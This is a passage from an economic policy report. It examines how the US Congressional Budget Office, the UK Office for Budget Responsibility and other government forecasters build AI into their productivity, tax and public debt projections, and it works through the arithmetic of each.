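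More recent forecasts in the actuaries' memo are mostly higher. The Trustees assume that business productivity will grow 2.00 percent a year, while S&P Global projected 2.04 percent from 2035 to 2055 and Moody's Analytics 2.13 percent from 2036 to 2056. For the whole economy, the White House's Office of Management and Budget projected productivity growth of 2.41 percent in 2035, well above the 1.93 percent in the Trustees' most favourable set of assumptions, although all four sitting Trustees hold posts in the same administration.

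## The Congressional Budget Office: a small AI effect in the baseline

The Social Security Trustees considered AI but left their growth assumption unchanged. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the nonpartisan agency that supplies the US Congress with budget estimates, has included an AI effect in its baseline since February 2026. It assumes that AI will add about 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth up to 2036.

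CBO projects the federal budget over ten years and extends the projection to thirty. Congress measures proposed laws against this baseline, so CBO assumes that current tax and spending laws stay in force, along with any changes already written into them. In its January forecast, CBO (2026) described its economic projections as falling "in the middle of the range of likely outcomes under current law". A small chance of very fast growth barely moves the middle of a range, so this approach alone keeps much of the possible effect of transformative AI out of the baseline.

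### How CBO projects productivity

CBO starts from potential output, the level of output that the economy can sustain. As Betz (2025) explains in *CBO's Economic Forecast*, the agency projects it with a Solow-type growth model, which combines estimates of the potential labour force, the services that the capital stock provides and potential total factor productivity (TFP) in the nonfarm business sector. A separate model projects actual output, which rises above potential in booms and falls below it in recessions.

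A rise in TFP increases output twice in such a model. It makes existing workers and machines more productive, and because people invest part of the extra income, the capital stock grows too. In the simplest textbook version, once capital has caught up:

*growth of output per worker = TFP growth / labour share*

With a labour share of 60 percent, an extra 0.1 points of TFP growth eventually adds about 0.17 points to the growth of output per worker.

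CBO projects long-run TFP growth using a weighted average of growth over the past 25 years. The Social Security actuaries use a period about twice as long. A 25-year window ending in 2024 covers the second half of the fast growth of 1995 to 2005 and all of the slow growth since. The fast years will drop out as the window moves forward.

CBO then adjusts this average for policies or economic changes that differ markedly from those of the past 25 years. Betz gives the recent surge in immigration as an example. The new workers are younger and less educated on average than the rest of the workforce, which lowers TFP over the first five years. But some of them are scientists and engineers, whose inventions slowly raise TFP over ten years. CBO also adjusts TFP for public infrastructure, radio spectrum auctions and changes in research spending.

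This framework leaves out the mechanisms behind explosive growth, because it takes the labour force from population projections and labour stays scarce. If AI systems began to do research and sped up technological progress, the model would not produce the acceleration by itself. CBO's economists would have to decide how large it was and add it.

### How AI entered the baseline

CBO began with a descriptive overview, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential Effects on the Economy and the Federal Budget*, published in December 2024. It covers how AI could affect the budget through growth, employment and wages, the distribution of income, and the way the government provides services. CBO called the size, timing, and direction of the effects uncertain. For example, AI could raise revenue by enlarging the economy, or reduce it by shifting income from wages to more lightly taxed profits.

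CBO then included AI in the forecast it completed on December 3, 2025. When it published the first three years of that forecast in January 2026, CBO listed the adoption of generative AI among the forces supporting growth of 1.8 percent in 2027 and 2028. In the full ten-year outlook a month later, CBO (2026) again expected productivity to grow faster as more businesses adopt generative AI. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, puts the adjustment at 0.1 percentage points a year from 2026 to 2036.

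Quartz quotes CBO's reasons for its estimate. CBO expects the generative AI applications "currently in production" to make businesses more efficient and better organised, but gradually, because firms usually take years to fit such technologies into the way they work. Read literally, "currently in production" limits the estimate to the AI products of late 2025. Better models would add to it, and so would AI that can do most of a worker's job.

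CBO also acknowledged that AI might speed up the creation of new products and tasks, or might only keep innovation at the pace of the past two decades. In the second case, AI would add nothing to the projection, because the 25-year average already includes that pace. The 0.1 points are therefore best understood as what AI adds beyond the ordinary flow of new technology, which makes the figure slightly less cautious than it looks next to estimates of AI's total effect.

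CBO's estimate of 0.1 points a year is still near the bottom of the published range. Acemoglu's estimate is less than 0.07 points a year, and the OECD's first study put the addition to TFP growth at 0.25 to 0.6 points. But the AI effect is large compared with CBO's other adjustments. Betz reports that $500 billion of extra federal infrastructure spending, paid for by cuts elsewhere, would raise GDP by 0.12 percent in 2034. By then, AI's 0.1 points a year since 2026 will have raised output by about 0.9 percent.

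The AI effect is hard to see in the totals because other changes offset it, and lower immigration is one of the main ones. CBO projects roughly the same GDP growth in later years as it did in January 2025, before it made the adjustment. In CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026), potential output grows by 2.1 percent a year up to 2030 and by 1.8 percent from 2031 to 2036, because productivity, measured as output per member of the labour force, grows more slowly. AI's contribution should be larger in the 2030s than in the 2020s if it takes years to spread, but in CBO's projection it is too small to outweigh whatever else is slowing productivity growth.

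CBO also projects no visible disruption to employment from AI. It expects unemployment to settle at 4.2 percent in 2032. The share of adults in the labour force falls from 62.5 percent in 2025 to 61.9 percent in 2036, which CBO attributes to the changing make-up of the population. The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed expected that share to be 55 percent by 2050 if AI progress is rapid.

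CBO's stated figure for AI stops at 2036, but its debt projection runs to 2056. Output in 2056 would be about 1 percent higher than without AI if the extra growth ended in 2036, and about 3 percent higher if it continued through 2056. Neither increase would change the debt projection much.

### Debt in 2036 and 2056

CBO's February baseline has debt rising throughout the next thirty years.

| Fiscal year | Federal debt held by the public, % of GDP | Deficit, % of GDP |
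|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 101 | 5.8 |
| 2030 | 108 | |
| 2036 | 120 | 6.7 |
| 2040 | 129 | |
| 2056 | 175 | 9.1 |

*Debt Rises to 175% of GDP Under CBO's Long-Term Outlook*, published by the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), gives the thirty-year figures. CBO now projects debt of 172 percent of GDP in 2055, up from the 156 percent it projected a year earlier. In July 2025, Congress passed a large tax and spending law, which CBO expects to add $4.7 trillion to deficits by 2035.

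The budget outlook has mostly worsened since then. In August, CBO raised its estimate of the 2026 deficit from $1.9 trillion to $2.1 trillion, according to NJTODAY.NET's *CBO projects soaring federal deficits and record debt, sounding fiscal alarm* (2026). The Supreme Court had struck down many of President Trump's tariffs, and CBO cut its estimate of 2026 customs revenue by about $250 billion. By the end of August, eleven months into the fiscal year, the government had already borrowed $2 trillion, according to Revell's *Federal budget deficit hits $2T in first 11 months of fiscal year* (2026).

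CBO has not updated its long-run figures for the tariff ruling. In a September 24 letter to Senator Jeff Merkley, it still gave baseline debt in 2056 as 175 percent of GDP. CBO had estimated that the higher tariffs would reduce deficits by $3 trillion over ten years, roughly ten times the effect of the AI adjustment. CRFB's September projection puts debt at 122 percent of GDP in 2036 instead of 120.

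Merkley had asked CBO what would happen if interest rates rose gradually to one percentage point above the baseline. The Senate Budget Committee's *CBO Issues Scary As Hell New Debt Projections That Will Profoundly Impact* (2026), a press release from the committee's Democratic minority, reports CBO's answer that debt would reach 222 percent of GDP in 2056 and the economy would be 3 percent smaller than in the baseline. This scenario is close to realistic, since CBO had assumed that the government would pay an average of 4.1 percent on ten-year bonds in 2026, but the rate was 5.2 percent on the day of the letter.

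Ma (2026), in *CBO chief warns it's 'probably not plausible' that a strong economy alone*, lists heavy borrowing by the companies building AI data centres among the causes of those higher rates, along with oil prices, the strong economy and the government's debt. If Ma is right, AI is making federal debt more expensive before it has done much for productivity. CBO's February baseline includes a productivity gain from AI but was completed before most of this rise in interest rates.

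### Half a point faster or slower

CBO also publishes *The Long-Term Budget Outlook Under Alternative Scenarios for the Economy*, which reruns the thirty-year projection under different assumptions. The latest edition, CBO (2025), was published in May 2025 and has eight scenarios, six that change the economy and two that change the budget. In one pair, TFP in the nonfarm business sector grows 0.5 percentage points a year faster or slower than in the baseline.

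A half-point change in productivity growth makes a large difference to projected debt over thirty years. CRFB's paper *CBO's Alternative Long-Term Budget Projections* reports that in the 2023 edition, debt reached 181 percent of GDP by 2053 in the baseline, 137 percent with faster productivity growth, and 228 percent with slower growth. In the 2025 edition, faster growth lowered projected debt in 2055 from 156 to 113 percent of GDP, only a little above its starting level. The Bloomberg columnist Justin Fox pointed out that debt nearly stops rising in that case.

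CBO's scenarios are mostly sensitivity tests, since each starts by changing one assumption by a fixed amount, though CBO lets the rest of its model respond. In the slow case of the 2024 edition, according to the American Action Forum, a think tank, output in 2054 is about 14 percent lower than in the baseline and interest rates are half a point lower. If growth and interest rates both fall by about half a point, the gap between them, r minus g, hardly changes once the government has refinanced its old debt. The debt ratio must then change mainly because the primary balance does. Revenue follows the economy closely, but some spending, such as Social Security pensions that people already receive, does not.

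An AI boom would have to reduce debt in the same way. CBO's model assumes that revenue keeps pace with the economy. That assumption is reasonable for ordinary productivity growth but much less reasonable if AI shifts a large share of income from wages to profits.

Commentators have called CBO's fast case an AI scenario. The Irish Times' *Could AI help America out of its debt hole?* (2025) described it as the result of productivity growing half a point faster "because of artificial intelligence". But CBO's summary of the 2025 edition refers to changes in economic conditions and does not mention AI. A footnote in the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) cites the same half-point test from CBO's July 2022 outlook, published four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. CBO therefore cannot have chosen the half point with generative AI in mind, and it has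 used the same half-point difference in later editions.

An AI effect of half a percentage point is still plausible. It is within the OECD's range for TFP and is five times CBO's estimate. But the OECD projected extra growth for ten years, while the fast case continues it for thirty. The fast case also leaves out the unemployment and the fall in labour's share of income that faster automation might cause.

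CBO's newer analyses add little about faster growth. *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* (2026), published in April, presents four economic scenarios, each of which would raise the deficit by between $166 billion and $379 billion over ten years. Merkley's request for updates to the 2025 scenarios covered higher interest rates and a stabilised debt but not productivity, so the 113 percent figure still predates the 2025 tax law. If faster productivity growth still lowered debt by 43 percentage points, debt in 2055 would be about 129 percent of GDP.

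### How much growth would stabilise the debt

Neel Kashkari, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, put this question to CBO's director, Phillip Swagel, at a conference in October 2026. Swagel, who warned that he was doing the arithmetic on the spot, estimated that with interest rates of 4 to 5 percent, GDP would have to grow by 7 to 8 percent a year before adjusting for inflation, or 5 to 6 percent after. According to Ma, he thought it "probably not plausible" that growth alone would stabilise the debt, because a strong economy also raises interest rates and, by raising wages, Social Security benefits.

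Other estimates of the growth needed are much lower.

| Source | Real GDP growth, % a year |
|---|---|
| CBO baseline, 2027–2036 | 1.8 |
| The same with 0.5 points added | 2.3 |
| Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, to "grow our way out" | 3 |
| CRFB, to hold debt at 100% of GDP to 2036 | 3.3 |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model, to hold the debt ratio steady for a decade | 3.5–4 |
| Swagel, to stabilise debt | 5–6 |

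The debt equation explains most of the difference between Swagel's estimate and the others. If debt is 100 percent of GDP and the primary deficit stays at this year's 2.6 percent, nominal GDP must grow 6.8 percent a year to hold the debt ratio steady when interest is 4 percent, and 7.8 percent when interest is 5 percent. With 2 percent inflation, that means real growth of 4.8 to 5.8 percent, which is almost exactly Swagel's range. His estimate seems to leave out the extra revenue that growth would bring. CRFB's *Don't Count on Growth to Fix the Debt* (2026) includes it, and estimates that each additional 0.1 percentage points of growth lowers deficits by about $220 billion over ten years.

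Swagel's figure is therefore probably too high for a boom that raises both wages and profits. It would be more accurate if the gains went mainly to lightly taxed capital. CRFB notes that the required growth would be "significantly higher" in that case.

Even CRFB's 3.3 percent is far above CBO's range. To reach it, TFP would have to grow by about 2.5 percent a year for a decade, compared with an average of 1 percent over the past two decades and a post-war record of 1.9 percent, set between 1959 and 1968. The American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish* puts CBO's assumption at 1.1 percent, so TFP growth would have to rise by about 1.4 percentage points, nearly three times the half-point rise in CBO's fast case.

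CBO's uncertainty range also falls well below Swagel's numbers. CBO estimates a two-thirds chance that nominal growth will average between 2.7 and 5.1 percent a year from the end of 2024 to the end of 2036. Growth of 7.5 percent is about three times as far above the middle of that range as the upper edge is.

Forecasters who take AI seriously consider growth rates this high. Korinek and colleagues' "substantial" case and the median AI specialist's forecast for rapid progress in Karger and colleagues' survey both fall within Swagel's range. CBO has not published a thirty-year projection with growth that fast, so Congress cannot tell from its work whether debt would stabilise, or what would happen to interest rates and tax revenue in the meantime.

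### The case against any AI adjustment

Critics have also said that CBO expects too much from AI. Philip Luck, an economist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* that CBO should not yet count on AI at all.

Luck starts with the recent rise in US productivity growth, from about 1.3 percent a year between 2013 and 2019 to 2.4 percent since 2022. Output growth barely changed, but productivity grew faster because the growth of labour input fell by about 1.3 points a year. Luck thinks firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021, expecting demand to recover sooner than it did, and have been shedding them since. Productivity gains of this kind end once the surplus workers are gone.

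Earlier booms support this explanation. When the internet raised productivity between 1995 and 2000, output grew about 5 percent a year, well above its norm of 3 percent. After the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009, productivity rose because firms cut hours faster than output fell. The years since 2022 look more like the periods after those recessions. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's measure of TFP, which removes the effect of working people and machines harder, grew only 0.07 percent in the year to early 2026.

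Luck's most direct test compares industries. If AI had caused the acceleration, the industries most exposed to it should show the largest gains. Luck tried six measures of exposure, including one built from about two million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. None predicted which industries cut back on labour after 2022 or which saw productivity accelerate through 2024. The number of surplus workers an industry had kept did predict the cutbacks, even in regressions that also included AI exposure.

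This is good evidence that AI did not cause the recent acceleration. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve Board economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also judge that AI's effect on total productivity has been small so far and that the pickup probably has causes older than generative AI. They mostly completed the paper in June 2026.

The industry results are weaker evidence against CBO's adjustment, which forecasts gains from 2026 onwards. CBO expects AI's effects to build gradually, so it would not expect to find much in data that end in 2024. Even in mid-2026, Carollo and colleagues found that most firms used AI lightly or not at all. Luck says that the industry results rule out the kind of effect that forecasts now assume, but a comparison of industries over two or three years could easily miss an effect as small as 0.1 points a year.

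The estimated cost of a forecasting error has a similar problem, because it assumes an error much larger than CBO's AI adjustment. Using CBO's sensitivity figures, CSIS calculates that each 0.1 points of productivity growth changes federal borrowing by about $300 billion over ten years. The error would cost $1.1 trillion if half of the recent slowdown in hours reversed, and $2.2 trillion if all of it did. The larger figure corresponds to growth about 0.7 points a year below the forecast, seven times the 0.1-point AI adjustment. If that adjustment proved entirely wrong, the cost by the same rule would be $300 billion, or about 1 percent of the $24.4 trillion in deficits that CBO projects for 2027 to 2036.

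The larger figure would apply only if CBO had built the whole recent acceleration into its baseline, which it does not appear to have done. Munnell cites a CBO projection of 1.3 percent annual productivity growth, well below the recent 2.4 percent, even allowing for differences in what the two figures cover. CBO may have included some of the acceleration, since it projects faster growth up to 2030 than afterwards. Luck's warning applies more to forecasts such as the administration's 3 percent GDP growth than to CBO's 1.8 percent.

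Optimists accept most of the evidence but disagree about what comes next. In *What the Federal Reserve Is Saying About the State of the AI Revolution*, Pethokoukis (2026) is unsurprised that AI has contributed little to productivity growth so far, and expects it to contribute more. Douglas Elmendorf, a former CBO director, told the Columbia Gorge News that he would forecast a bigger AI boost than the agency's 0.1 points, though he doubted that anyone could know the right figure.

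CBO is moving towards Elmendorf's view. At the October conference, Swagel said the agency had detected an increase in TFP growth. Luck attributes most of the recent gains to a temporary adjustment in the labour market, so the two disagree about how much will last. Swagel added that CBO's next forecasts, due early in 2027, will incorporate its views on AI and show stronger growth, but not enough to stabilise the debt.

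## The UK Office for Budget Responsibility: productivity scenarios and a falling labour share

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), Britain's independent fiscal forecaster, includes AI in its baseline, as CBO does. It has calculated how much tax revenue the government would lose if AI halved the share of GDP that goes to wages and salaries. Separately, it has projected how faster productivity growth would affect government debt. It has not combined the two scenarios, although AI could easily cause both at once.

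The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) forecasts the economy and the public finances five years ahead, normally twice a year. Every other year it extends the projection to fifty years. The latest, in *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (July 2026), runs to the financial year 2075-76.

### A baseline that includes some AI

In the baseline, output per hour grows by an average of 1.4 percent a year. Growth starts at 1.0 percent in 2030-31, when the five-year forecast ends, climbs for about ten years and then stays at 1.5 percent. The OBR uses a Solow-type model like CBO's, with government capital, such as roads and hospitals, as a separate input:

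*output = TFP × private capital^0.23 × government capital^0.10 × hours worked^0.67*

Each exponent is the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1 percent. The OBR assumes long-run TFP growth of 1 percent a year. As in CBO's model, growth in the capital stock adds to this, so output per hour eventually grows by 1 / 0.67, or about 1.5 percent a year.

In a model of this kind, the exponent on hours is also labour's share of income if firms pay workers what they add to output. Because the exponent is fixed, labour's share cannot fall, however much work AI takes over. The OBR also has to choose a rate of TFP growth, because the model does not generate one.

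Debt rises from 95 percent of GDP in 2030-31 to about 300 percent in 2075-76. Ageing and the cost of health care push spending before interest from 40 to 49 percent of GDP, while revenue stays at about 41 percent. The OBR doesn't expect governments to let debt get that high. To keep debt at 95 percent of GDP in 2075-76, the government would have to improve the primary balance by 3.8 percent of GDP in 2031-32, roughly what it expects to collect in onshore corporation tax, and maintain that improvement.

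The OBR assumes that total factor productivity growth will rise from 0.8 percent a year in 2030-31 to 1.0 percent, partly because the impact of Brexit fades and partly because the effect of AI grows. It does not say how much of the 0.2-percentage-point increase comes from each.

### The November 2025 estimate of AI's effect

The OBR had estimated AI's effect eight months earlier in a briefing paper, *Forecasting productivity* (2025). Its central estimate is that AI will add 0.2 percentage points a year to UK productivity growth over the next decade. In alternative scenarios, AI adds less than 0.1 points or as much as 0.8. The OBR expects most of the effect in the second half of the decade, according to Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain’s Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025).

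The OBR based these numbers on the economic literature, including estimates by Acemoglu, the OECD, and Aghion and Bunel, and on its own analysis of the UK. In that analysis, the OBR estimated that over ten years AI could substitute for the work of about 10 percent of the labour force and complement the work of a further 30 percent.

An extra 0.2 points a year would make output per hour 2 percent higher after ten years. If that all comes from the 40 percent of workers whom AI affects, their productivity gain averages about 5 percent. Korinek and colleagues put the gain on an affected task at 35 percent or more. Both figures can be right if AI helps with about a seventh of these workers' tasks, or if many employers barely use it. Either could be a reasonable description of 2025, but is less convincing for 2035.

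The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* cites OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points a year to UK labour productivity growth over the next decade, the largest gain in the G7 after the United States. The OBR's central estimate is half the low end of that range, and its highest estimate is in the middle.

The briefing paper accompanied a forecast in which the OBR lowered its estimate of annual productivity growth by 0.3 percentage points, more than AI's expected contribution. The OBR said the rebound it had expected after the pandemic and the energy crisis had "not materialised", according to the BBC's *UK growth forecasts lowered from next year* (2025).

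Even after that cut, the long-range baseline depends much more on a recovery from past shocks than on AI. The UK's TFP grew by about 1.3 percent a year in the three decades before the 2008 financial crisis and has grown by 0.2 percent a year since 2009. A return to 1.0 percent would reverse nearly three-quarters of that slowdown, and an AI effect of 0.2 points would account for about a quarter of the improvement.

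Output per hour has grown by an average of about half a percent a year since the 2008 financial crisis. If that rate continued and AI added 0.8 percentage points to annual growth for fifty years, productivity would grow by 1.3 percent a year, just below the baseline of 1.4 percent. If whatever has held productivity back since 2008 continues to do so, AI could therefore have a large effect on British productivity without raising growth above the official projection.

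### Two growth rates taken from the past

The OBR then reran the projection with faster and slower TFP growth. It gives a larger long-term effect from AI as one reason for the faster case, but it based both growth rates on British history rather than a model of AI.

| | Lower productivity | Baseline | Higher productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFP growth, % a year | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Period with similar growth | since 2009 | none | three decades before the financial crisis |
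| Growth in output per hour, % a year | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| GDP in 2075-76, compared with baseline | 35% lower | | 17% higher |
| Primary deficit in 2075-76, % of GDP | 23 | 7 | 2 |
| Debt in 2075-76, % of GDP | rises almost 2.5 times as fast as in the baseline | 300 | 180 |
| Immediate tightening needed to hold debt at 95% of GDP, % of GDP | 8.6 | 3.8 | 1.8 |

Like CBO's alternative scenarios, these cases are closer to sensitivity tests. The capital stock adjusts to the new rate of TFP growth and earnings follow productivity, but interest rates and the division of income between wages and profits do not change.

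The higher-productivity case, the most optimistic projection by the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) for productivity in a world with AI, is well within past experience. The OBR compares generations by how much GDP per person grows over an expected lifetime. For someone born in 1991, it almost triples in the baseline. In the higher-productivity case it grows almost as much as for someone born in 1961, and in the lower case only as much as for someone born in 1901.

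Output per hour in Britain grew by about 3.75 percent a year between 1946 and 1973. The OBR mentions this period as a possible "more optimistic scenario still" but does not use it, because the conditions were specific to that time. Britain was rebuilding after the war, had more room to catch up and adopt existing technology, and benefited from an unusually favourable international environment.

This is a good reason not to expect the post-war boom to return, since a country can copy methods already in use elsewhere only until it has caught up, and growth has slowed across the rich countries over the past fifty years. It is a weaker reason for leaving the post-war growth rate out of a scenario, because the OBR used two other periods that also had special conditions. The decades before the financial crisis included a rapid expansion of world trade, which the OBR notes has since stopped. The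 years since 2009 included a financial crisis, Brexit, a pandemic and an energy shock, and the OBR expects the forces that have weighed on productivity to last but not to be permanent.

A scenario also needs only a plausible cause of fast growth, which can differ from the historical one, and AI could provide it. If the best AI systems can do far more than most firms use them for, those firms again have a great deal of existing technology to adopt. The 3.75 percent rate is close to the 3.5 percent GDP growth that the median US economist in Karger and colleagues' survey expected in the late 2040s if AI progresses rapidly, so it isn't extreme in the debate about AI. If output per hour in Britain grew that fast from 2031, it would be about 2.7 times its baseline level by 2075-76. By comparison, GDP in the OBR's faster case ends 17 percent above the baseline.

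The two cases are also lopsided, with TFP growth 0.3 points above the baseline in one and 0.8 points below it in the other. Some pessimism is understandable, since productivity has "repeatedly disappointed" the OBR, in the words of the Resolution Foundation's *Trend setters*. But the range of the scenarios is a poor fit for the OBR's uncertainty about AI. The OBR's highest estimate of the AI effect is 0.6 points a year above its central estimate. If the extra 0.6 points lasted ten years, GDP would end up about 6 percent above the baseline, well inside the range, but if they lasted from 2031 to 2075-76, GDP would be about 30 percent higher, far outside it.

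### Why faster growth reduces debt

In the higher-productivity case, debt still rises throughout but ends near 180 percent of GDP instead of 300. Nearly all of this improvement comes from an assumption about government spending.

The OBR assumes that public sector pay, state pensions and welfare payments rise with average earnings, and that public investment rises with GDP. It holds other spending at the same real amount as in the baseline. If this other spending were 10 percent of GDP in the baseline, it would be 8.5 percent in an economy 17 percent larger and 15.4 percent in one 35 percent smaller. Total spending before interest is about 5 percent of GDP lower in the scenario with faster productivity growth and 16 percent of GDP higher in the one with slower growth. Revenue stays at the same share of GDP in both.

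The results differ so much partly because the OBR tests a much bigger fall than rise in TFP growth, and partly because governments in the slow case never adjust to being poorer. The OBR describes the slow case as a possible "edge case" for that reason.

The faster case assumes equally unusual restraint, with governments leaving much of the extra money unspent for 45 years. In a variant, the OBR lets total spending before interest keep pace with GDP, and debt ends only slightly below the baseline's 300 percent of GDP.

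In the variant, the only remaining effect of faster growth is on r minus g. An extra 0.4 points of growth reduces a debt of 300 percent of GDP by about 1.2 percent of GDP a year, and by much less in the earlier decades, when debt is smaller. This gain is small compared with the primary deficit, which reaches 7 percent of GDP. It also depends on interest rates staying the same when growth rises. The OBR held rates fixed in the productivity cases, although it has another model in which they respond to saving and investment. It used that model to estimate that debt of 300 percent of GDP would raise interest rates by 2.2 points.

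The variant looks more realistic for ordinary growth. British public spending has mostly stayed between 35 and 45 percent of GDP since the Second World War, through long periods of strong growth. Hospitals and schools have to compete with private employers for staff, so their costs rise as the country gets richer. The OBR thinks the drop to 180 percent is probably an upper bound on the fiscal benefit of this faster growth.

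The public finances also depend on which parts of the economy become more productive. The Office for Budget Responsibility expects public health spending to rise from 8 to 13 percent of GDP, partly because productivity grows more slowly in health care than in the rest of the economy. It also ran a projection without these extra cost pressures, which could disappear if new technology made health care more productive or governments kept costs down. In that projection, health spending reaches about 9 percent of GDP and debt about 190 percent, almost as large an improvement as in the higher-productivity case. AI that transformed office work but did little for hospitals could instead add to the pressures by widening the productivity gap that makes health care more expensive.

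### What happens to tax if the wage share halves

In a separate calculation, the OBR estimates how much revenue the UK would lose if AI shifted income from wages to more lightly taxed profits.

Whether AI would cause such a shift is an open question. The OBR uses a framework from Acemoglu, in which the effect depends on how far AI replaces workers, how many new tasks it creates for them, and how much more productive it makes them. When AI takes over workers' tasks, most of the income from those tasks goes to the AI's owners. New tasks that need human workers shift income back towards labour. AI that makes workers more productive raises both wages and the return on capital, so labour's share could rise or fall.

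History gives some support to the baseline's assumption that the labour share will not change. The UK labour share has stayed at around 55 percent of GDP since the mid-1980s, even as computers and the internet spread. This measure includes employers' social contributions and the income of the self-employed; wages and salaries alone are about 40 percent. For AI to cause a lasting fall, it would have to take over more work relative to the work it creates than earlier technologies did. AGI would do this, because it could also do most of the new tasks.

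In its illustrative case, the OBR has wages and salaries falling from 40 percent of GDP in 2030-31 to 20 percent in 2075-76, with profits taking up the difference. The average tax rate is 46 percent on wages and salaries and 27 percent on profits. The effect on revenue is therefore:

*change in tax = −(20 × 0.46) + (20 × 0.27) = −9.2 + 5.4 = −3.8 percent of GDP*

Tax falls from about 38 percent of GDP to just over 34 percent. The loss of 3.8 percent of GDP happens to equal the improvement in the primary balance that the government would already need in the baseline, but it builds up over 45 years. If it builds up evenly and interest rates don't change, it adds roughly 90 percent of GDP to debt by 2075-76.

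The result depends on the 19-point gap between the tax rates on wages and profits, which may be too wide. The OBR counts income tax and National Insurance (the UK's social security contributions) as taxes on wages. Together they raise about 18.5 percent of GDP, and dividing that by the 40 percent of GDP paid in wages and salaries gives a rate of 46 percent. But people also pay income tax on pensions, rent, dividends and self-employment, and that revenue would not disappear if wages fell. The rate on profits includes corporation tax and capital gains tax but not the income tax that shareholders pay on dividends. With a gap of 10 points, the loss would be 2 percent of GDP.

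The loss could also be larger. The OBR warns that profits from AI may arise abroad or in places that existing taxes do not reach. If the UK could tax none of the extra profits, it would lose the full 9.2 percent of GDP. The OBR also assumes that tax policy stays the same for 45 years while the tax base changes radically. It mentions proposals to tax consumption, wealth or the use of AI more heavily, but does not estimate what they would raise.

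The Office for Budget Responsibility places a halving of the wage share at the upper end of the scenarios in the economic literature, but the share falls by less than half a percentage point a year. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme case for the United States, labour's share is about 15 percentage points lower by 2030 than it would be without AI. A government could adapt its tax system much more easily to a change spread over 45 years than to one that takes four.

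### Faster growth and lower wages together

The OBR holds GDP at its baseline level while wages' share of it halves. This isolates the effect of the shift and makes the arithmetic easy to follow, but it is an odd description of an economy. Firms would replace workers on that scale because AI was cheaper, and the savings would normally raise output. GDP would stay close to the baseline only if AI were barely cheaper than the workers it replaced, or if most of the gains went abroad.

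The higher-productivity case, conversely, leaves out any fall in the labour share, because average earnings rise in step with productivity. In its summary, the OBR acknowledges that growth from AI could come with a shift from wages to lower-taxed profits, but it does not project the two together. Adding up its separate results gives a rough idea of what a combined projection might show.

| In 2075-76 | Baseline | Higher productivity | Halved wage share | Both |
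|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP (baseline = 100) | 100 | 117 | 100 | 117 |
| Tax, % of GDP | 38 | 38 | 34 | 34 |
| Tax revenue (baseline GDP = 100) | 38 | 44 | 34 | 40 |
| Primary deficit, % of GDP | 7 | 2 | 11 | 6 |
| Debt, % of GDP | 300 | 180 | about 390 | about 270 |

The last column and the deficit and debt figures in the halved-wage column are simple calculations from the OBR's figures, not OBR projections. In the combined case, the country is 17 percent richer than in the baseline but collects about 5 percent more tax in real terms. The shift away from wages cancels about three-quarters of the improvement in debt that faster growth would bring.

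These calculations leave out any change in spending, which would depend on why wages fell behind. If employment held up and pay lagged, average earnings would grow by about 2.1 percent a year in the halved-wage case instead of 3.7 percent. With inflation at 2 percent, real pay would barely rise for 45 years. Public sector pay and welfare payments would also grow more slowly, which would offset some of the lost revenue. State pension growth would slow less, because the UK's "triple lock" raises pensions by at least 2.5 percent a year. If AI instead removed jobs and the remaining workers kept their pay, the government would make no such savings and would have to support more people out of work.

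Much faster growth would more than offset the revenue lost from a falling wage share. If GDP in 2075-76 were 2.7 times its baseline level, roughly what post-war productivity growth would produce, and the wage share still halved, real tax revenue would be about 2.4 times its baseline level and total wages about a third higher. The government could pay for every service in the baseline and run a large surplus, although it would be under pressure to spend much more. A falling wage share is most dangerous to the public finances when AI displaces many workers but adds little to growth. The OBR's illustrative case is therefore a useful warning about moderately productive AI, but it is of little use for assessing AI that is transformative in the sense of causing very fast growth.

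### The October 2026 outlook

The Office for Budget Responsibility's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published with the Budget on 28 October, has the same medium-term forecast for total factor productivity growth as in March. Any reassessment of AI since March was either too small to change that forecast or offset by something else.

The outlook ends in 2031-32, before the OBR expects most of AI's effect to arrive. Its overview focuses mainly on energy prices and interest rates, which have both risen sharply since March. The overview also lists productivity growth and pressure on departmental budgets among the main uncertainties, but does not single out AI. None of the outlook's ten boxes on special topics, which include water companies and mergers in the oil and gas industry, has AI in its title.

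The outlook includes a new estimate of how borrowing would change if productivity growth differed from the forecast. Growth half a percentage point a year higher could reduce annual borrowing by as much as £50 billion, while growth half a point lower could increase it by £40 billion. Half a point is two and a half times the OBR's central estimate of AI's contribution to productivity growth, but well below its highest estimate.

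## Pension and budget projections in the European Union, Japan, Canada and Australia

Governments' long-run growth assumptions tend to follow historical averages, and several agencies have cut theirs in the past five years, according to the Australian Treasury's *Treasury Submission to the Select Committee on Productivity in Australia* (2026). The projections of the European Union, Japan, Canada and Australia mostly fit this pattern. Australia probably comes closest to including a large AI scenario, because its Treasury has published a range of faster growth rates that it links to AI. But even the top of that range, 2 percent a year, is below Australia's growth in output per hour in the 1990s.

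| Projection | Runs to | Growth assumed, % a year | How the rate is set and where AI comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Ageing Report, 2024 edition | 2070 | GDP: almost 1.5 | One long-run TFP growth rate for all countries; assumptions published in November 2023 |
| Japan's pension valuation, 2024 | about 2120 | TFP: 0.2, 0.5, 1.1 or 1.4 | Four cases, guided mainly by past growth |
| Canada Pension Plan, 32nd actuarial report | at least 75 years ahead | Labour productivity: 0.8 (finance department's assumption) | Actuary builds up real wage growth from several components |
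| Australia's Intergenerational Report, 2026 | 2065–66 | Labour productivity: 1.2 (Treasury's AI scenarios: 0.5 to 2) | Past average adopted in 2022; Treasury expects AI to help reach it |

The growth figures measure different things, and labour productivity usually grows faster than TFP.

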